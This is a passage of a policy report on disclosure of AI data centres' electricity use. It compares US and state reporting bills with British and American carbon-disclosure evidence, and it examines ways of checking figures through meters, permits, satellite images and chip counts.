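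Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the first Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (S. 3732) in February 2024. The bill would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to design a voluntary reporting system with no size threshold or penalties. AI developers disclose little voluntarily, so the system would probably have attracted mainly companies that already published their figures.

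The 2026 version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), would require operators of large AI data centres to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would put the reports on a public website. The Senate bill is numbered S. 4727, and its House companion is H.R. 9183.

#### What the bill improves

Publication is the main improvement on the EU scheme. The EU regulation makes every site's figures confidential, whereas an operator here could have a figure withheld only if it fell under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The EPA would also have to require enough detail to verify a report. Operators would list power from the grid, on-site plants and backup systems separately, so the figures would include the gas plants missing from utilities'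 returns.

The threshold is also hard to evade because it applies to any site, or group of connected sites, whose rated capacity or peak load exceeds 50 MW. A company could not avoid it by dividing a campus into two 45 MW halves, but it could still build two 45 MW data centres a few miles apart, and neither would have to report. At 80 per cent load, each would use about 315 GWh a year, nearly 40 times as much as the median site in the EU's first round of reporting.

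#### Loopholes in the bill

The exemption may be wider than it looks. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about shops' income from food stamps, the Supreme Court held that a company need not show that publication would cause it substantial harm, and that information can count as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private. An operator that has never published its electricity use would therefore have a fairly good claim to secrecy, while Microsoft and Meta, which publish figures for sites they own, would have a weak one. Congress could remove this reward for secrecy by stating in the bill that a site's annual electricity use is never confidential.

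The penalty has a similar gap. The EPA must seek corrective action if an operator breaks the reporting rules, but it may impose a penalty only if no report has arrived six months after the due date. An operator could file on time, leave out its electricity use and apparently face no penalty. More than a quarter of the Dutch sites in the EU's second round sent returns of this kind. The EPA would base the amount on the size of the site and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no minimum, and an administrator who disliked the law could choose never to impose a penalty.

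The bill sets no deadline for the EPA to write the reporting requirements. The agency must first consult a group that NIST is to convene from industry, universities, campaign groups, tribes and local governments. That group has no deadline either. Operators cannot sensibly report until the requirements exist, so the first reports might be years away. The bill also authorises no extra money for the work.

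The bill places the reporting duty on whoever operates the data centre, as in Europe. xAI would have to report for large data centres it runs itself, but a developer that rents its computing would have nothing to file and no duty to supply data. The EPA would have to ask operators for performance per watt and carbon intensity per task, although a colocation operator does not know what tasks its tenants' servers perform. The bill covers a facility that "houses and operates" AI infrastructure at scale, a phrase it does not define. A colocation operator might argue that it only houses the servers and that its tenants operate them.

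H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Representative Nanette Barragán, who leads the House bill with Representative Don Beyer, sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and her party will control the House in the next Congress. A new version would still need the Senate's agreement and the president's signature.

#### Other federal bills

S. 4213, a rival bill before the U.S. Congress, would have operators report to the state in which each data centre stands. The fine for negligent reporting would be $20,000 a day, according to congress.wiki's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*. A flat fine is a much heavier burden for small sites. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a 25 MW site running at full load spends about $15 million a year on electricity. A year of fines would total $7.3 million, adding nearly half to that bill. For a 500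 MW site, the same fines would add 2.4 per cent. The Markey bill's penalty, which scales with the site, is fairer, though a company can't know in advance what it would pay.

The Clean Cloud Act would require data centres above 100 kW and the utilities that serve them to report electricity use, and the EPA would publish figures for each site, according to congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*. The agency could then compare the two reports of the same electricity. But the bill would also charge fees on high-emission electricity, which gives opponents a reason to reject all of it.

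### State laws and proposals

States seem to have been more willing to regulate data centres' grid connections and water use than to require annual electricity figures. Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, requires customers seeking a connection of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and similar requests elsewhere in the state. Minnesota's HF 16, enacted the same year, allows officials to ask developers for water estimates before they apply for a permit. Neither law appears to require annual public reporting of electricity use.

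Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists 17 measures in 15 states as of 15 March 2026, including the Minnesota law. Some of the bills cover electricity as well as water. California's AB 1577 would require data center owners with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report monthly to the state's energy commission. They would list their total consumption and on-site generation, and separate renewable power supplied directly to the site from certificates for power that was not. This would avoid the confusion in the EU's renewable figures. However, the commission could publish only anonymised totals.

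Colorado's SB 26-102 would require annual electricity reports from operators of new or expanded data centres that add more than 30 MW of peak load. The state health department would publish the information it compiled. From 2031, utilities could not supply a site that failed to match its consumption with renewable power hour by hour, to the extent regulators found this feasible. This sanction is much stronger than a fine, but it would apply to the matching rule and apparently not to the reports. An existing 100 MW site that did not expand would be exempt from both requirements.

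California's AB 2619 is formally about water, but it would require owners renewing a business licence to report, under penalty of perjury, how much water power stations used to generate the electricity the owners consumed. Owners would need to know their electricity consumption to calculate this, although the bill does not require them to publish their consumption.

| Measure | Status | Who reports | Size | Who can see a site's figures |
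|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed November 2026 | Data centres | 1 MW or more | EIA |
| Revised Form EIA-861 | Law signed December 2026 | Utilities | Not yet clear | Nobody, as utilities report totals |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Federal bill | Operators | Above 50 MW | Public, with exemptions |
| Clean Cloud Act | Federal bill | Data centres and utilities | Above 100 kW | Public |
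| California AB 1577 | State bill, March 2026 | Owners | 500 kW or more | State energy commission |
| Colorado SB 26-102 | State bill, March 2026 | Operators | Above 30 MW, new or expanded | Health department, which publishes a compilation |

None of these measures requires a report from a developer that rents its servers.

### Arguments over compulsory reporting

Supporters want public figures mainly to help grid planners and residents. Maksimov argues that planners need them because demand is growing faster than the data about it. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, issued its rarest level of alert and cited data centres as a direct threat to reliability. Residents need the figures because developers often negotiate in secret. In a statement from Senator Markey's office (2026), Tyson Slocum of the campaign group Public Citizen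 complained that developers "lock all the detail behind non-disclosures", so communities cannot judge a proposed site.

The Markey bill would help residents less than Slocum suggests, because its annual reports would begin only once a data centre is running, after the council has voted on it. Residents could look up the same company's other sites, but California's AB 1577 would deal with the problem more directly by requiring developers to give the local authority estimates when they apply for a permit.

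Data-centre companies generally treat their energy figures as proprietary, but a confidential survey largely addresses that concern. They can also object to the cost of reporting, which they may pass on to customers. That objection is weak against the EIA's form, which costs $827 to complete, while a 1 MW site running at full load spends about $613,000 a year on electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour. It is stronger against the Markey bill, which also covers noise, light pollution and the electronic waste from a model's whole life cycle. Operators also cannot fairly complain that the EIA has singled them out, since it already surveys factories.

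Some campaigners instead want a longer list of questions. The Federation of American Scientists argued that electricity alone does not capture AI's environmental footprint and that policymakers should also track water and emissions, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026). Congress could require the metered electricity figure within a year and let the EPA add water and emissions as NIST's group agrees on how to measure them.

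## Audits, penalties and evidence from older disclosure schemes

The EU reporting scheme is only three rounds old and the American bills have not become law, so it is too early to measure their effect on data centres' electricity use. Researchers have had longer to study laws that make companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. The best studies, in Britain and the United States, each estimate that these laws cut emissions by about 8 per cent, although the authorities there seldom or never fined anyone.

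### Carbon reports by British companies

Since 2013, companies of any size that are incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their scope 1 and scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. They must also give an intensity ratio, which divides emissions by a measure of activity such as sales. The board approves the report, the company's auditor reviews it, and directors who are reckless about the rules face fines.

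Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 British companies that had to disclose their emissions with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU that did not. They subtracted the change in the second group's emissions from the change in the first group's to remove influences common to both, such as fuel prices. The British companies cut their scope 1 emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The emissions figures came from the EU's carbon market, where accredited outsiders verify each site's emissions, so changes in annual reporting could not have produced the fall.

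The 8 per cent is an average across companies, so the cut in their total emissions could have been well below that. The British companies emitted an average of 808,000 tonnes a year, but the median was 47,000, so a few large emitters produced most of the total. Companies with many sites, spread over several countries and industries, cut their emissions less than simpler ones.

Other estimates vary. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) puts the cut at about 16 per cent. Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, notes that this estimate covers only companies that already reported voluntarily, and describes a study of 139 companies that found little evidence of large cuts. Witney concludes that the law probably led to a single lasting reduction rather than yearly cuts, and that nobody has shown why companies made it. None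 of these studies shows any effect on scope 3 emissions.

#### The extension to unlisted companies

In 2019 the government extended the duty to large unlisted companies and partnerships under Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting (SECR). A company counted as large if it met at least two of three thresholds: turnover of £36 million, a balance sheet of £18 million, or 250 employees. These companies report their UK energy use as well as emissions, unless they used 40,000 kilowatt-hours or less.

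The energy department (DESNZ) reviewed the framework in *The Companies (Directors’ Report) and Limited Liability Partnerships (Energy and Carbon Report)* (2026), using gas and electricity meter readings to estimate its effect. The review compared reporting businesses with businesses outside the scheme, weighted so that both groups' past energy use followed the same trend. Energy use in the reporting businesses was 4.5 per cent lower than expected in 2020 and 6.2 per cent lower in 2021, but the effect in 2022 was unclear. A cautious estimate from the same data puts the reductions at only 1.5 and 2.2 per cent. In a survey, a quarter of the companies that complied said the scheme had led them to use less energy.

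The evaluators concluded that 14 to 23 per cent of covered companies probably do not comply. The regulator checked 27 early reports and found that all gave emissions and most gave energy use, though some contained errors or omissions (IAS Plus, *FRC publishes review findings on SECR*, 2021).

SECR has a good compliance record for a scheme with such weak penalties, given that the EU database received returns from about a third of the estimated number of data centres. *SECR at Seven*, a company blog post from Company Record, notes that SECR has no penalty of its own beyond the ordinary fine for filing accounts late. The most likely explanation for its record is that companies put the figures in a document that they already have to file and that their directors approve, whereas European data-centre operators had to find a new website and register on it.

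Britain shared one of the EU's problems, which was not knowing who had to report. Officials had expected SECR to cover 11,300 companies, but the evaluators put the number at 19,900.

### The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The EPA has required large American industrial sites to report their emissions since 2010. The most common reporting threshold is 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. In the first year, 6,200 sites reported 3.2 billion tonnes, roughly half of the country's emissions.

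A data centre that buys all its power from the grid would normally fall outside the programme, but one with its own gas plant could come under it. At 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, 25,000 tonnes corresponds to

25,000,000,000 g ÷ 500 g = 50,000,000 kWh,

or 50 GWh, which a plant of 5.7 MW would generate in a year at full load.

Sites certify their own figures. The reporting software warns them of likely errors as they enter data, and the EPA then runs electronic checks and questions sites about anything odd. The EPA could fine a site up to $37,500 for each day of a violation, but Tomar (2023) reports in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* that it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. Tomar does not estimate how many sites failed to report.

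Tomar compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. The study left out power plants, municipal waste sites and all sites in California. After the EPA published the first figures in January 2012, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent relative to the Canadian ones.

Tomar favours benchmarking as the explanation, with managers comparing their site with others in the industry and copying the better ones. The gap between high and low emitters within an industry narrowed, and sites cut more if their owners often looked up rivals' financial filings. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, but sites in states whose senators supported climate laws cut about 5 per cent more than others, perhaps because some companies expected tougher laws.

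### Publishing figures and merely collecting them

American sites began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the results until two years later, so the effect of publication can be separated from that of measurement. Tomar estimated earlier emissions from the carbon monoxide that sites had already been reporting, and found no significant change when measurement began. After publication, emissions fell by about 11 per cent on this estimate.

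The result for the private phase is imprecise, compatible with anything from a 3 per cent cut to an 11 per cent rise. Sites also knew from 2009 that their figures would become public, unlike companies whose reports stay secret.

A second test is more convincing. The figures published in January 2012 were for 2010, so managers could not yet see their competitors' 2011 emissions. Sites that looked worse than their neighbours on the 2010 figures cut emissions more during 2012, while the unpublished 2011 figures did not predict which sites would cut. If managers had been acting only on what they knew about their own sites, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts better because they were newer.

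Emissions from each site were already public in the EU's carbon-market register when the British law required companies to add them up and print the total in their annual reports. This apparently had an effect, so figures may need to be easy to find as well as public.

The EU's database, the AI Act's documentation and the EIA's proposed survey all give data to officials while keeping most of it from the public. Judging by Tomar's evidence, these schemes are unlikely to reduce electricity use by themselves. They could still be useful, because grid planners need the figures whether or not companies act on them.

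### City building laws

A number of American cities require owners of large buildings to report their energy use, and some publish the results. These laws give weaker evidence of the effect of disclosure, because several places have added building performance standards, which set deadlines for buildings to meet limits on energy, water or emissions. Where both apply, it is hard to tell whether a building saved energy because its figures were published or because it had to meet the limit.

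Performance standards show how easily a general law can miss data centres. *Voters are Mad about Data Centers, One Policy Offers a Way Forward* (DeSousa, 2026) counts seven standards that cover data centres and eight that neither mention nor exempt them. The St. Louis standard exempts them.

Energy use per square metre, a common way to compare buildings, also works badly for data centres. A 5,000-square-metre office that uses 200 kWh per square metre a year consumes 1 GWh, while a data centre of the same size drawing 10 MW all year consumes 88 GWh. Comparing the two does not show how well either is run, so data centres need their own category.

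### Ways to improve a figure without saving energy

Companies can comply with a reporting law and still choose what readers see. Researchers have measured some of the ways they do this, but the evidence that they do it deliberately is patchy.

Sites that eventually left the American programme had cut their reported emissions by 33 per cent, while later entrants' emissions had grown by 10 per cent. Some of the leavers may have aimed to get below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold, but a factory that was closing down would also show falling emissions. An unusual cluster of sites just below the threshold would help researchers tell the two apart, but those sites don't have to report.

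A company could stay below a site threshold by building several smaller sites, as it could under the Markey bill. A second threshold based on the company's total consumption would prevent this. This second threshold should apply to the whole corporate group, because a company can also move equipment into a subsidiary or sell it to a separate owner, as M1 did in Singapore.

Tomar tested whether American companies had cut their emissions by moving production abroad. This seems unlikely, because the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move. Downar and colleagues counted only scope 1 emissions, so they could not rule out that the companies they studied had moved emissions to scope 2 by shutting their own power plants and buying electricity instead.

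An AI developer could go further by renting servers instead of owning them, which normally moves the emissions to scope 3. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that companies' scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times their scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. At that ratio, a law limited to scopes 1 and 2 would miss 92 per cent of total emissions.

British law lets each company choose its own ratio for reporting carbon intensity. Downar and colleagues found that the British companies' carbon intensity fell by about 13 per cent when emissions were divided by the cost of goods sold, but by 10 per cent when divided by sales. An AI developer whose electricity use rose from 1 to 1.5 TWh while its revenue rose from $5 billion to $15 billion could report that its electricity intensity had halved.

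The American programme allows less choice of method. Operators of small boilers may calculate emissions by multiplying the fuel burned by a standard factor, but operators of larger ones must use stricter methods. The strictest requires continuous monitoring of emissions, which has a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000.

A company's choice of base year affects how large its growth looks. If its consumption grows by 50 per cent a year, it can report a rise of 50 per cent since last year or 125 per cent since the year before. DESNZ's review warns that businesses that start with partial figures will appear to get worse when they add the missing sources, which may discourage them from doing so. A law could deal with both problems by fixing the base year and requiring companies to recalculate its figures whenever their reporting boundary changes.

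### Audits and automatic checks

Auditors offer two levels of confidence in a reported figure. For limited assurance, they question managers, compare the figure with earlier years, and state that they found no sign of a material error, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decision. For reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary financial audit, they test the underlying records until they can state that the figure is materially correct. The accountants' reviews of Microsoft's and Alphabet's environmental figures provide limited assurance.

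Automatic plausibility checks, like those the European Commission plans for its database, use software to compare each figure with physical limits and the rest of the return, so they need no auditor.

Suppose a site with a 20 MW supply used 120 GWh last year and again this year, but reports only 100 GWh for this year. The most it could have used is

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 MWh, or about 175 GWh,

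so the software accepts the figure. It would have stopped an operator who entered 100,000 GWh by confusing units. An auditor giving limited assurance would probably ask about the fall from 120 GWh, but might accept the answer that a tenant had left. One giving reasonable assurance should ask for the electricity bills and find the missing 20 GWh.

The software is the cheapest of the three, because the authority pays for it once and can use it to check every return. Reasonable assurance costs more than limited assurance because it takes the auditor longer. British companies spend an average of £7,100 a year on SECR, of which about £4,600 goes on consultants, auditors, monitoring equipment and other outside help. That is unlikely to pay for much auditing. Investors told the evaluators that limited verification reduced their confidence in the data.

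The EU requires outside verification in its carbon market because companies there pay for their emissions and could save money by underreporting them. American sites had less reason to misreport. Tomar thinks widespread misreporting is unlikely, partly because the carbon monoxide figures, which sites report separately, point to the same fall in emissions.

AI disclosure rules would probably make the best use of auditors by requiring reasonable assurance on the annual metered electricity use of the largest sites and automatic checks on everything else. An auditor can test a year of electricity bills fairly quickly. Estimating the electricity used by one model requires more judgments, so even an expensive audit could show only that the developer had applied its own method correctly.

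### Cutbacks in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending reporting for 46 categories of emission source, almost the whole American programme. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026. Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026) reports that the agency expected to finalise the repeal by the new deadline. It does not appear to have done so yet.

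Some of the industries that report want to keep the programme. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the rules on methane while keeping the federal system. EDGI (2025), a group that monitors federal environmental data, called the reporting costs insignificant in a comment opposing the repeal. The repeal would end a source of public data on data centres' own gas plants just as companies are building more of them.

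Britain has made smaller changes. According to Company Record, a rise in the company-size thresholds in April 2025 reduced the number of businesses that SECR covers. DESNZ's review recommended keeping the scheme with amendments. In September 2026 the government proposed removing the directors' report, where many companies print their energy figures. Slaughter and May's *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026) explains that ministers do not intend to prescribe a new place for the energy figures in the annual report, and have no plans at this stage to require audits of sustainability figures. If the energy figures appear in different places in different reports, they will be harder to find and compare.

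A disclosure law for AI would be harder to undo if the statute itself specified the figure to report, the deadline and the duty to publish. The EPA's programme is easier to repeal because Congress funded it but left the agency to write the rule.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

An 8 per cent saving would matter less in a fast-growing industry. If electricity use at AI-focused data centres keeps growing by 50 per cent a year, the time it takes to cancel out a single 8 per cent cut is

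ln(1 ÷ 0.92) ÷ ln(1.5) = 0.21 years,

or about two and a half months. At the 17 per cent growth of data centres as a whole, it takes just over six. The case for disclosure in AI therefore has to rest mainly on what planners and the public learn from it.

There are also too few developers to repeat the studies. Suppose ten developers had to report, and their growth rates typically differed from the average by 30 percentage points. The uncertainty in their average growth would be about 30 ÷ √10 = 9.5 points, more than the effect researchers would be looking for. With so few companies, an authority would also struggle to spot an odd return by comparing it with the others. But an inspector could visit all ten every year, which the EPA could not do with 8,200 emitters.

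Customers' inability to compare AI products may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because American factories cut their emissions without clear pressure from customers. Chatbot users cannot see how much electricity an answer used, and a figure per question would be hard to compare between services. Benchmarking should work reasonably well for cooling and power equipment, which data centres have in common. It will probably work worse for models, because developers would be comparing systems that do different tasks.

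Data-centre operators face the kind of political pressure that Tomar thinks influenced factories. DeSousa reports that 44 of 45 American ballot measures on data centres went against them in the November 2026 elections. An operator that expects tighter laws has a reason to cut its published consumption, but also a reason to withhold the figure if the law allows it.

Leased computing is the biggest difference between these older schemes and disclosure by AI developers. The measured cuts were in emissions from sites that companies owned and ran themselves, and none of the British research shows an effect on scope 3, which is where most of the electricity use falls for a developer that rents its servers. Such a developer can choose a more efficient model or a cleaner region, but it cannot replace the data centre's chillers. Having to publish its electricity use could lead it to bargain for better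 ones, but only if the cloud company or data-centre operator has to give it the meter readings.

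## Checking reported figures against meters, permits and chip counts

An authority can enforce a reporting duty only if someone other than the reporting company has evidence of the true figure. For a data centre on the grid, the utility has that evidence. Officials who issue permits, companies that sell chips and anyone who can buy a satellite image have weaker evidence. Most of this weaker evidence shows how much power a site could draw, so an inspector can use it to work out the most electricity the site could have used in a year, but not to confirm the exact total.

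### Ireland's metered statistics

Ireland's Central Statistics Office measures data centres' electricity use without asking the operators. It found that they used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23 per cent of the country's metered electricity, up from 18 per cent in 2022. Their consumption grew by 10 per cent in 2025, while that of all other customers grew by 2 per cent.

The series also shows how much the EU reporting scheme missed. Irish meters recorded 6,339 GWh of electricity use at data centres in 2023. The 18 sites that submitted returns to the EU for that year reported 1,412 GWh, or 22 per cent of the metered total.

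ESB Networks, which runs the distribution grid, gives the CSO its meter readings, but its records do not mark which customers are data centres. According to the CSO's *Background Notes*, statisticians searched about 2.6 million meters for them. They looked for the names and aliases of known operators, checked heavy users in certain business parks, and examined every meter recording more than 1 GWh a year. If a heavy user had few employees and no other explanation for its electricity use, such as cement-making, they treated it as a data centre.

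An operator could avoid the name search by having a shell company sign the electricity contract. The 1 GWh check is much harder to avoid, because 1 GWh a year is an average draw of only 114 kW. A 100 MW site running at full load would need at least 876 meters to stay under that threshold. A shell company can still hide who is responsible for the electricity, so the statisticians can count a warehouse full of servers correctly without knowing which AI developer uses them. A law could address this by requiring large customers to tell their utility who owns them and who uses the servers.

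The meters are accurate, so most of the error comes from choosing which ones to count. There is no agreed definition of a data centre, and a new site may use too little electricity at first for the search to find it. The CSO revises earlier years when it discovers such mistakes. The mistakes probably have little effect on the national total, because a few large sites use most of the electricity.

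Other governments could copy the method if utilities had to share their readings. But the CSO publishes only totals, and a statistics office normally can't hand one customer's readings to an inspector. A disclosure law should therefore give inspectors their own right to see those readings.

The statistics also leave out electricity that never passes through a grid meter. That gap may grow because Ireland's new connection policy requires data centres to have their own generation or storage, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026).

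### Grid connections, gas turbines and permits

A grid-connection agreement sets the maximum power a site may draw. The utility holds the agreement, and the regulator can usually ask to see it. Any operator that needs the grid must sign one, but it can request far more power than it will use. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, treats an announced site as a claim on power, not as consumption.

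Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how little such an agreement may reveal. It belongs to SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was still studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW, because xAI had not made a final request. A year later, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, the site used no utility power and got all its electricity from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

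Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's IT power at 946 MW. For companies other than the biggest cloud providers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* normally assumes that a site can draw 1.4 times as much power in total as its computing equipment. Epoch AI also puts the average consumption of large AI sites at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. On these assumptions, Colossus 2 would use

946 MW × 1.4 × 8,760 hours × 0.6 to 0.8 = 7.0 to 9.3 TWh a year,

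about as much as all the data centres in Ireland. As long as it runs entirely on its own turbines, none of this appears on a utility's electricity meter.

The gas supplier's bills could provide a rough estimate of the missing reading. If the turbines burned 20 TWh of gas in a year and turned 30 to 40 per cent of it into electricity, they generated 6 to 8 TWh. It would be better to require the operator to meter the turbines' output and to use the gas bills as a check.

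Air-quality permits are the main public record of on-site power plants. They list the number and capacity of turbines and diesel backup generators. Many local authorities in the United States publish the permits online, but in other countries they may not be publicly available. Total backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, so it is a rough guide to the site's size. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand.

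Permits can also list different equipment from what is on site. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported that Mississippi let xAI run temporary turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. In March 2026 the state issued a permit for 41 permanent generators with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW. By mid-May xAI had installed none of them, but Cleanview counted about 59 other turbines in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. The permitted capacity was close to the capacity on site only by coincidence.

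Public records may also be in a subsidiary's name. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* describes a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP, which alleges that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech illegally operated 27 turbines. A search for "xAI" might miss documents in MZX Tech's name.

### Estimating a site's power from satellite images

Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. It estimates that these sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. It finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. A row of cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

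Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant shows roughly how much power they can draw. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

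The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. The images of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

The model is less reliable than this match suggests. According to product specifications, the true capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had a reference figure, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those figures, so some agreement was inevitable. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that four-fifths of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that it puts at 100 MW would probably have between 71 and 140 MW of IT power.

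Larger mistakes happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove more heat. The figure was unrealistic for a building of its size.

Anyone with a modest budget can buy satellite images, and an operator cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead. The operator could hide the cooling plant inside the building, as Amazon's standard design already does, though Epoch AI expects this to become less practical as AI servers produce more heat. Sharp images are taken only occasionally. Blurrier ones are available about every three days if there are no clouds, Epoch AI notes. Neither kind shows whether the equipment is running. Thermal images from drones can show that, but only for the moment of the flight, so they cannot show a year's consumption.

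The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes its work harder to repeat. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

An estimate that may be wrong by 40 per cent could reveal that an operator has never reported or has entered kilowatts instead of megawatts, but it won't reveal that an operator has understated its consumption by a tenth. In the EU's first round, failure to report was a larger problem than understatement.

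### A company filing that tested the estimates

SpaceX's application to list its shares, published in May 2026, provided a rare test of an outside estimate. Eight months earlier, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The filing listed about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first group of machines.

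The power estimate was impressively close, within 5 per cent. The chip count is weaker evidence for satellite methods because Elon Musk had been posting about the site, and the analysts may have had other information from the industry. Epoch AI's current figures for the site cannot test those methods either, because Epoch AI revised them using the filing.

A dispute in January 2026 provides a second test. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed 350 MW of cooling, although Musk had claimed a gigawatt. The filing gives 220 MW for the second group of machines, bringing the first two groups to 430 MW, and Epoch AI dates the second group to about April. The figure from the images was therefore much closer to the truth than Musk's. Both tests concern one site with unusually visible equipment, so they are weak evidence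 of how well the method works elsewhere.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Total power demand can be estimated from chip sales without locating the data centres. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 by each chip's rated power, which comes to about 12 GW. It then multiplied by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the server, networks, cooling and power losses. This gives a demand of about 30 GW if every chip runs at full power at once.

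The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that chip manufacturers know their sales exactly, but outsiders must rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates. A government could require manufacturers to report sales by customer. Even then, a developer could avoid being counted by renting chips or buying them through an intermediary, and sales records do not show where the chips went or whether they are switched on.

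Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, based his estimate of AI's power demand on how many AI chips factories could make. VU Amsterdam's *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025) reports his estimate that the chips made in 2023 and 2024 drew between 3 and 5.2 GW. Including the rest of the servers and the cooling, the total was as much as 9.4 GW at the end of 2024. He thought it could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025.

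Using these two figures, de Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, put AI's emissions for 2025 at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2. The top of that range is too high for a whole year, because it assumes that AI drew 23 GW from January. If demand had risen steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW, the average would have been about 16 GW and the year's electricity use

16.2 GW × 8,760 hours = 142 TWh.

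That is at the lower end of the 140 to 190 TWh that the IEA's growth rates imply for AI-focused data centres. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because the IEA also relies on equipment shipment data, and an error in that data could affect both. Some of the IEA's shipment data comes from commercial datasets that, as de Vries-Gao complains, outsiders cannot easily check.

De Vries-Gao also examined the disclosures of 11 large buyers of AI systems and found that none gave a figure for AI. Google said in 2022 that AI accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of its energy use, but had not updated the figure by May 2025.

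### From electricity to compute

An inspector who knows how much power a site draws can estimate how much computing it does:

Number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

Compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The power per chip includes the chip's share of server and network equipment. Utilisation here means the calculations the chips performed as a share of the most they could have performed, not the share of installed power they used.

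Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, is a convenient starting point. Epoch AI puts the first 100,000 at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, at 139 MW of IT power, or about 1.4 kW each. A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.2 could therefore run

100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 1.4 kW) = 59,500 chips,

or about 60,000.

Newer chips draw more power but are much faster. SpaceX's figures work out at 1.9 kW per GB200 chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of 2.17 kW. The table compares the two chips at a site that draws 100 MW for 90 days, using 216 GWh. The speeds are for 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use.

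| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with server and network | 1.4 kW | 2.17 kW |
| Chips at the site | 59,500 | 38,400 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Most compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

The newer chip delivers about 60 per cent more compute for the same electricity. Sites also differ in compute per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI estimates that its chips are equivalent to 818,000 H100s, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

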